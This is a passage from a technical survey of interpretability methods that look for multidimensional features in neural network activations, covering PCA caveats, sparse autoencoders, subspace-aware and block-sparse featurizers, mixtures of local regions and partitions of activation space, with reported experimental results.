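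Dyer and Kording also illustrate how PCA can miss a pattern that is obvious to the eye. They draw three sets of points with the same principal components: a simple cloud, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. PCA uses only the variances of the coordinates and the correlations between them, which are the same for all three.

The same caution applies to the curves for ordered concepts like years or character counts. A wave along one component does not show that the concept is cyclical or that the model computes with waves. A random walk would leave December far from January, so a closed ring of months is more informative than an arch.

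### Cases where leading components are enough

Principal components can be useful despite these problems. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. To test whether the leading components were meaningful, the researchers set all later ones to zero and ran the rest of the network. It kept most of its accuracy with relatively few components.

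They also considered whether the helix could be a phantom oscillation. Smooth data would produce waves of steadily increasing frequency, but the components had other patterns too, including a split between even and odd numbers of protons. A smooth trend cannot produce that split, because the split separates each number from its immediate neighbours. Changing the helix also changed the predictions in an orderly way. For example, stretching it along its axis shifted them all by a constant amount.

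Kitouni and colleagues cite the success of LoRA as further evidence that principal components are meaningful, but a low-rank update can work even when activations fill the whole space. Their projection test is much better evidence, though it concerns networks with a narrow task, where the remaining dimensions have fewer uses than in a language model.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a comparable case in a language model. They gave Qwen3 1.7B long sequences of symbols generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states, and each state produces symbols with its own probabilities. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far.

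The researchers projected the residual stream onto its leading principal components and trained a linear probe to read the belief state from them. They then copied eight components of the 2,048-dimensional residual stream from one sequence into another. In most layers, this shifted the model's prediction towards the one that fitted the copied belief. PCA chose these directions without any information about the output, so it is harder to object that a search had found an artificial pathway.

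With nine components, the probe for one hidden Markov model worked well in early and late layers but less well in the middle ones. With 243 components, it was almost perfect from layer 1 onwards, so the middle layers still held the belief state, but partly outside the leading components. Even when the probe scored well overall, the beliefs it recovered were visibly noisy, so it had captured their main arrangement but not every detail.

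The model also didn't necessarily use a belief state that a probe could read. When predictions depended on a long history, probes already worked well in the first three layers, but copying even the whole activation there failed to steer the prediction. The same happened in OLMo-2 1B, which was worse at the task.

Dai and colleagues fitted a separate PCA to sequences from each hidden Markov model. As with other repetitive prompts, the information needed for the task therefore had a good chance of appearing in the leading components. It might not appear there if the PCA were fitted to ordinary text.

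### How to test a projection

The most direct test is to run the model on the projected activations and measure its loss. Starting with one layer is best because errors at successive layers add up. The loss should also be broken down by type of token, since an average over all text reveals little about a feature that matters once in 10,000 tokens. A few hundred examples that contain the feature can show whether the model still handles them.

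The next test is to keep the subspace fixed and change the text, using longer passages, harder examples or other languages. If the projection fails, refitting it to the new text at the same rank can help locate the cause. If the refitted projection works, the original text probably didn't make enough use of some directions. If it also fails, the rank may be too low, or variance may be the wrong criterion. Fitting a subspace of the same rank to match the model's output, instead of to capture variance, can distinguish these. If that subspace works on new examples, the rank was sufficient.

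Any result also needs to be compared with chance. A random subspace of 64 dimensions keeps an average of 64/4,096, or 1.6 per cent, of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional space. This is a suitable baseline when researchers keep only a subspace and discard the rest. When they remove a subspace, a random change of the same size is a fairer control than removing a random subspace of the same rank, because deleting the eight leading components changes an activation much more than deleting eight random directions. For an apparent curve, suitable controls include shuffled labels and a random walk with the same number of points.

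The discarded part needs inspection too. With U and μ as before, it is

r = (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ).

Measuring the length of r can miss a feature that a probe would detect. Suppose r has 4,000 dimensions, and its values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared length is then about 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 90 across tokens. A feature of size 10 adds about 100 when it is active, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. A probe along the feature's direction would detect it almost every time. Researchers who suspect a particular feature can train such a probe on r. If they don't know what to look for, they need a method that can find rarely active directions, such as a sparse autoencoder trained on r.

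## Interpretability methods that look for subspaces

A sparse autoencoder can find features that contribute too little variance for PCA to keep, but it splits a multidimensional concept across several dictionary entries. Someone who examines the entries one at a time may not notice that they belong together. Some researchers group the entries after training, and others have built methods whose basic units are subspaces or regions.

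### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

For a sentence about a cold Tuesday in 1987, one term could be a point on the weekday circle, another a point on a temperature curve, and a third a point on a curve for years. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of dictionary entries can reconstruct every point on it. The group can have no more entries than the dimension of the smallest subspace containing the manifold, so the limit for a circle, which lies in a plane, is two. In tiling, each entry instead responds to only part of the manifold, such as Monday on a circle of the days of the week. In shattering, the cleanest form of tiling, these parts hardly overlap. In dilution, several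 partly redundant entries are active at every point, and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

Suppose the manifold lies in a flat region of k dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised decoder captures it if the dictionary contains k entries that span exactly this region, every pair of entries in the dictionary overlaps by less than 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. The decoder picks entries one at a time, always choosing the one that best matches what remains of the activation. The limit on overlap ensures that an entry outside the group of k is never the best match.

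The limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a six-dimensional curve like the one for character counts. Even 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would include a pair that overlaps by about 0.09, and trained dictionaries contain entries that overlap far more. A trained SAE also computes all its coefficients in one step instead of selecting entries one at a time. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable dictionary could capture a manifold, but not that training will produce such a dictionary.

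Training can favour tiling. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions, u and v. To rebuild a point of length one halfway between them, an SAE needs a coefficient of about 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. With an extra entry pointing straight at the point, it needs only a single coefficient of 1. The usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients is therefore lower with the extra entry, even though u and v already span the plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that any such extra direction lowers the loss if a feature's values are spread evenly over a circle or sphere and the penalty isn't too large.

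Many SAEs have no such penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. They have a different problem when a concept has more dimensions than the number of entries that can be active for it. If only one entry can be active at a time and its coefficient can have either sign, reconstructing a circle to within 10 per cent of its radius takes 16 entries, and reconstructing it to within 1 per cent takes 158. For a sphere, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many entries. Researchers call this division of one concept among many entries feature splitting.

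### Tests on artificial data and Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested their account on artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, at random orientations, and added together points from four shapes at a time. They then trained SAEs with 512 entries and varied how many could be active. The SAEs captured the shapes best when that number was intermediate. Unrelated shapes shared entries when it was too low, and the SAEs spread each shape across redundant entries when it was too high.

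The best score came with about four active entries. This is puzzling, because four of these shapes need about ten coordinates on average, and the clearest groups of entries appeared when between 8 and 16 could be active. The test was also easier than a real model would be, because the 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total and could have fitted into 128 without overlapping.

The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and looked at concepts such as colour, temperature, age and year. They added entries one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of each manifold the SAE reconstructed. The score kept rising well after the number of entries exceeded the manifold's dimension, which is a sign of dilution. For the year concept, most of the SAEs had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten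 years, and others that responded to the decade.

Tiling may explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different dictionary entries, since a curve can be divided among entries in many ways. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, individual directions matched poorly, but the coefficients gave similar coordinates for points on the same manifold. Tiling could also explain why steering with one entry is unreliable, because moving an activation along a direction that fits one part of a curve soon takes it off the curve.

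### Regrouping the pieces

Entries that belong to the same manifold leave a pattern in when they are active. Entries for Monday and Tuesday rarely respond to the same token, while entries that capture a shape together usually do. To find such patterns, Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each entry is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1). They then fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

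p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active. Jᵢⱼ measures the link between entries i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The method groups entries with strong links of either sign, then checks that the coefficients in each group fit in only a few dimensions.

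In a small test with three entries each for colours, weekdays and temperature, these links separated the concepts cleanly, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active given that another is. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not separate them cleanly. On a full dictionary for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

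Grouping methods can be less accurate when concepts often occur together. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) measured how well single SAE entries recovered known shapes in artificial data, and found a score of 0.36 out of a perfect 1. Two other grouping methods raised this to 0.60 and 0.65 when concepts occurred independently, but only to 0.41 and 0.59 when some tended to occur together. Bhalla and colleagues themselves regard regrouping as a workaround until better methods exist.

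### Entries that are nearly always active

Although SAEs are designed to produce sparse codes, some of their entries are active on a large share of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that these entries tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions and reconstruct particular directions in the residual stream. An SAE's coefficients usually can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two entries.

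The researchers then removed the subspace spanned by these dense entries from the activations and trained a new SAE. This suppressed new dense entries, so the original ones seem to reflect the activations rather than an accident of training. Some of the original entries tracked a token's position or part of speech, and others reconstructed a leading principal component. A few ordinary coordinates would describe a small, constantly used subspace more simply than a sparse dictionary would.

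### Dead features and the active subspace

Other entries are never active. Wang and colleagues call an entry dead if it stays inactive over ten million tokens. In a published collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they found the most dead entries in the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers, where effective rank was lowest.

A likely reason is the way training starts. A random direction points partly along dimensions in which attention outputs hardly vary, so the entry responds weakly to real activations. If its coefficient never ranks among the largest, the entry has no effect on the reconstruction, and training never improves it. Wang and colleagues therefore start every entry inside the active subspace:

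D ← DUUᵀ,

where the rows of D are the random starting directions and the columns of U are the strongest singular directions of a sample of activations. The encoder starts as the transpose of D. Only the starting point changes, so training can still move entries out of the subspace. This matters because weak directions can contain useful features, and the researchers report that their SAEs still reconstructed that part of the activations.

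This change nearly eliminated dead features in SAEs with 32,768 entries trained on attention outputs. With a million entries, many features were still dead, and reducing their share from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent also required replacing the usual training algorithm, Adam, with SparseAdam. Adam keeps adjusting an inactive entry according to its past errors, while SparseAdam updates only the entries that currently affect the error. Wang and colleagues have not established how low rank causes dead features, and their method helps little where activations fill most of the space.

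### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi change the units of the dictionary instead of regrouping them later. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, SASA, has K groups of r directions each. For an activation h, it computes a vector pₖ = Eₖh for each group, keeps the s groups with the longest vectors and adds up their outputs Dₖpₖ. Training minimises

‖h − Σ Dₖpₖ‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖\*,

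where the first sum covers only the groups kept and the second covers all of them. The symbol ‖·‖\* stands for the sum of a matrix's singular values, so the penalty encourages each group to use fewer dimensions. Nothing penalises the individual coordinates inside an active group, which removes the reward for extra directions. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the researchers prove that the best solution uses one group that spans the feature exactly. They have no such proof for activations that contain several features at once.

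One experiment compared SASA with three ordinary types of SAE in GPT-2. Each had 24,576 directions and could use about 120 coefficients at a time, which for SASA meant 20 groups of six. The table gives the best result among the ordinary SAEs for each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (higher is better) | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
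| Mean absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of predictions from written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when the main entries for a feature do not activate on some inputs because other entries represent that part of the feature. For example, an entry for words that begin with S might not activate on "seven" if another entry represents that word. The family test covers ten sets, such as weekdays, colours and animals. It compares a whole SASA group with single SAE entries, so its design favours SASA.

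Comparing the methods on identifying the family member, such as which weekday a text mentions, is fairer because each method can use up to six directions. However, the researchers picked the entries that best detected the family as a whole. An entry that responds equally to all weekdays would do well in that selection but wouldn't help distinguish Monday from Tuesday. SASA also left 1.3 per cent of the loss unrecovered, more than four times as much as the best SAE.

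Groups do not always correspond to single concepts. One GPT-2 group contained days, months, years and seasons in separate regions, which may be why written explanations were less accurate. In Mistral 7B, one group contained the months in a ring. In prompts where a month should come next, deleting this group's subspace from the activation reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Deleting the weekday group's subspace barely changed that probability. The month subspace therefore matters, but the model must also use other information, because nearly half the probability remained.

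### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use nearly the same approach for vision models. A block-sparse featurizer divides its dictionary into blocks of b directions and allows only a few blocks to be active. With b = 1, it is a kind of SAE. They tested three versions, all trained to minimise reconstruction error:

- The vanilla version learns separate directions for reading and writing, and keeps a fixed number of blocks with the longest coefficient vectors.
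- The Grassmannian version uses the same perpendicular directions for reading and writing.
- The group lasso version shortens every block's vector by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if nothing is left, with an added penalty on the lengths.

All three allow negative coefficients. With only positive ones, two perpendicular directions would cover only a quarter of a circle around the origin. The choice of blocks depends only on length, and rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change length. The individual axes therefore have no fixed meaning, and the researchers apply PCA within each block to see how its concept varies.

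On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a single SAE entry. In a real model the true shapes are unknown, and larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by counting the bits needed to describe an activation: which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Listing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of coefficients has to list 48 entries out of 24,576, which takes about 497 bits. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

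The researchers also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many they used. The average stable rank levelled off near three, so they conclude that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions. But stable rank can understate the number of dimensions because it depends heavily on the strongest direction. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block represented the orientation of curves with waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, which accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. If each wave splits its variance equally between two dimensions, the stable rank is only about 3.4, although it takes six dimensions to account for 89 per cent of the variance.

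That block covers curves at every angle, whereas earlier researchers had found separate neurons and SAE entries for different angles. An SAE can therefore obscure the structure that these angles share. Some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which fits the wave that repeats twice per full turn.

Jerpelea and Ananthram found that concepts can still split between blocks. They created 128 features, half of them straight and half curved, and trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 256 three-dimensional blocks. Its average score of 0.77 was much better than an SAE's and didn't fall when concepts tended to occur together. But some curved features split between two blocks, and the ones that split varied between training runs. This happened even with as many blocks as features.

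The two blocks start to learn the same feature at about the same time, then become nearly perpendicular, each covering variation that the other misses. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by preventing two blocks with similar directions from being active together, which forces each to learn the whole feature. The share of curved features that the blocks recovered well rose from 77 to 90 per cent. They used the original method on real vision models, and most features there were split across several blocks.

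Blocks can also combine unrelated features. In the same artificial data, one three-dimensional block sometimes contained as many as three separate one-dimensional features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), which uses labelled objects to guide training, reports that groups selected from three other methods mixed unrelated parts of images.

The evidence for block-sparse featurizers comes mostly from images, where concepts such as lighting and orientation vary smoothly. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison with SAEs to models that control robots. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun doubt that the approach will suit every domain. SASA's results in GPT-2 and Mistral are the closest evidence for language models.

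### Mixtures of local regions

A different approach divides activation space into regions and describes each with its own small set of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model in which an activation from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z contains the coordinates along them. Training maximises the probability the model assigns to real activations. The researchers used between about 1,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered a broad theme such as films, with directions that separated genres. Others covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts.

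To test whether these parts could isolate a fact such as a city's continent, they copied selected parts from one prompt's activation to another's. In Llama, this worked 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for SAEs and 81.1 per cent for distributed alignment search (DAS), which is trained on the task. When the test was to isolate which multiple-choice option the model was selecting, the regions scored 70.5 per cent and DAS scored 91.7 per cent. For steering, moving an activation towards a region's centre usually worked better than adding an SAE direction, but prompting worked better than either.

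This model assumes that each activation comes from one region, whereas an SAE adds several features together. If Tuesday can occur in a text about films or about football, each topic's region needs its own copy of the weekday circle. When Fel and colleagues tested the method on sums of known shapes, it recovered 38 per cent of their variance. Adding the learned subspaces together instead raised this to 88 per cent, so the method had found useful subspaces but combined them wrongly. Bhalla and colleagues found that a mixture of this kind explained about 55 per cent of the variance in Llama, compared with at least 84 per cent for their main SAEs.

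Concepts also span multiple regions. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours and found that 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one neighbour. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise shared the theme "emotions". Someone studying emotions would therefore have to group such regions, much as others group SAE entries.

### Dividing the whole space

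In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn instead rotate the whole activation space and divide it into perpendicular subspaces. Their method finds each activation's nearest neighbour within each subspace and adjusts the rotation to reduce the distances between neighbours. It merges subspaces that contain much of the same information.

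To see why this can work, suppose four-dimensional activations contain two independent circles, one for weekdays and one for months. In a random sample of 50 activations, nearly every one shares its weekday with at least one other and its month with at least one other. Almost every activation therefore has a nearest neighbour at distance zero in each circle's plane. If each plane instead combined one coordinate from each circle, an exact match would usually require the same weekday and the same month, and more than half of the activations would have no match.

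In GPT-2, the subspaces corresponded closely to variables in circuits that earlier research had identified. In models with around two billion parameters, the method found separate subspaces for facts given in the prompt and facts learned in training. A strict partition limits what the method can represent, because the dimensions of the subspaces must add up to the width of the model. Many mutually exclusive features, such as the days of the week, can share one subspace, but concepts that vary independently and overlap in direction can't each have their own subspace.

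### What each method assumes

All of these methods make assumptions about how many units there are, how large they are and how they combine.

| Method | Number of units | Size of each unit | Units in one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Chosen in advance | One direction | A few, added together |
| SASA | Chosen in advance | Up to a chosen maximum | A few, added together |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Chosen in advance | Usually the same for all | A few, added together |
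| Local regions | Chosen in advance | A centre and ten directions | One region |
| Partition of the space | Adjusted by merging | Varies, with a fixed total | All of them |

No single subspace size suits every concept. A three-dimensional block is too small for the curve for character counts, which spans six dimensions. The weekday circle needs only two, so an unrelated feature could occupy the block's third dimension. Reducing SASA's groups in GPT-2 from six directions to two raised the average absorption of concept families from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, almost as high as in the best ordinary SAE.

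Letting group sizes vary has proved difficult. SASA's penalty is meant to shrink oversized groups, but on artificial data, groups matched to one-dimensional features still had an effective rank of 4.2, down from 7.1 without the penalty. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but the larger blocks captured most of the one-dimensional features because their coefficient vectors tended to be longer. Correcting for length made training favour the one-dimensional blocks too much. Training did not find the correct assignment of features to blocks, even though it would have given a lower error.

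The number of active blocks also affects which features are found. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data, every activation contained exactly four features. When they allowed eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split across several blocks. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and it probably changes from token to token.
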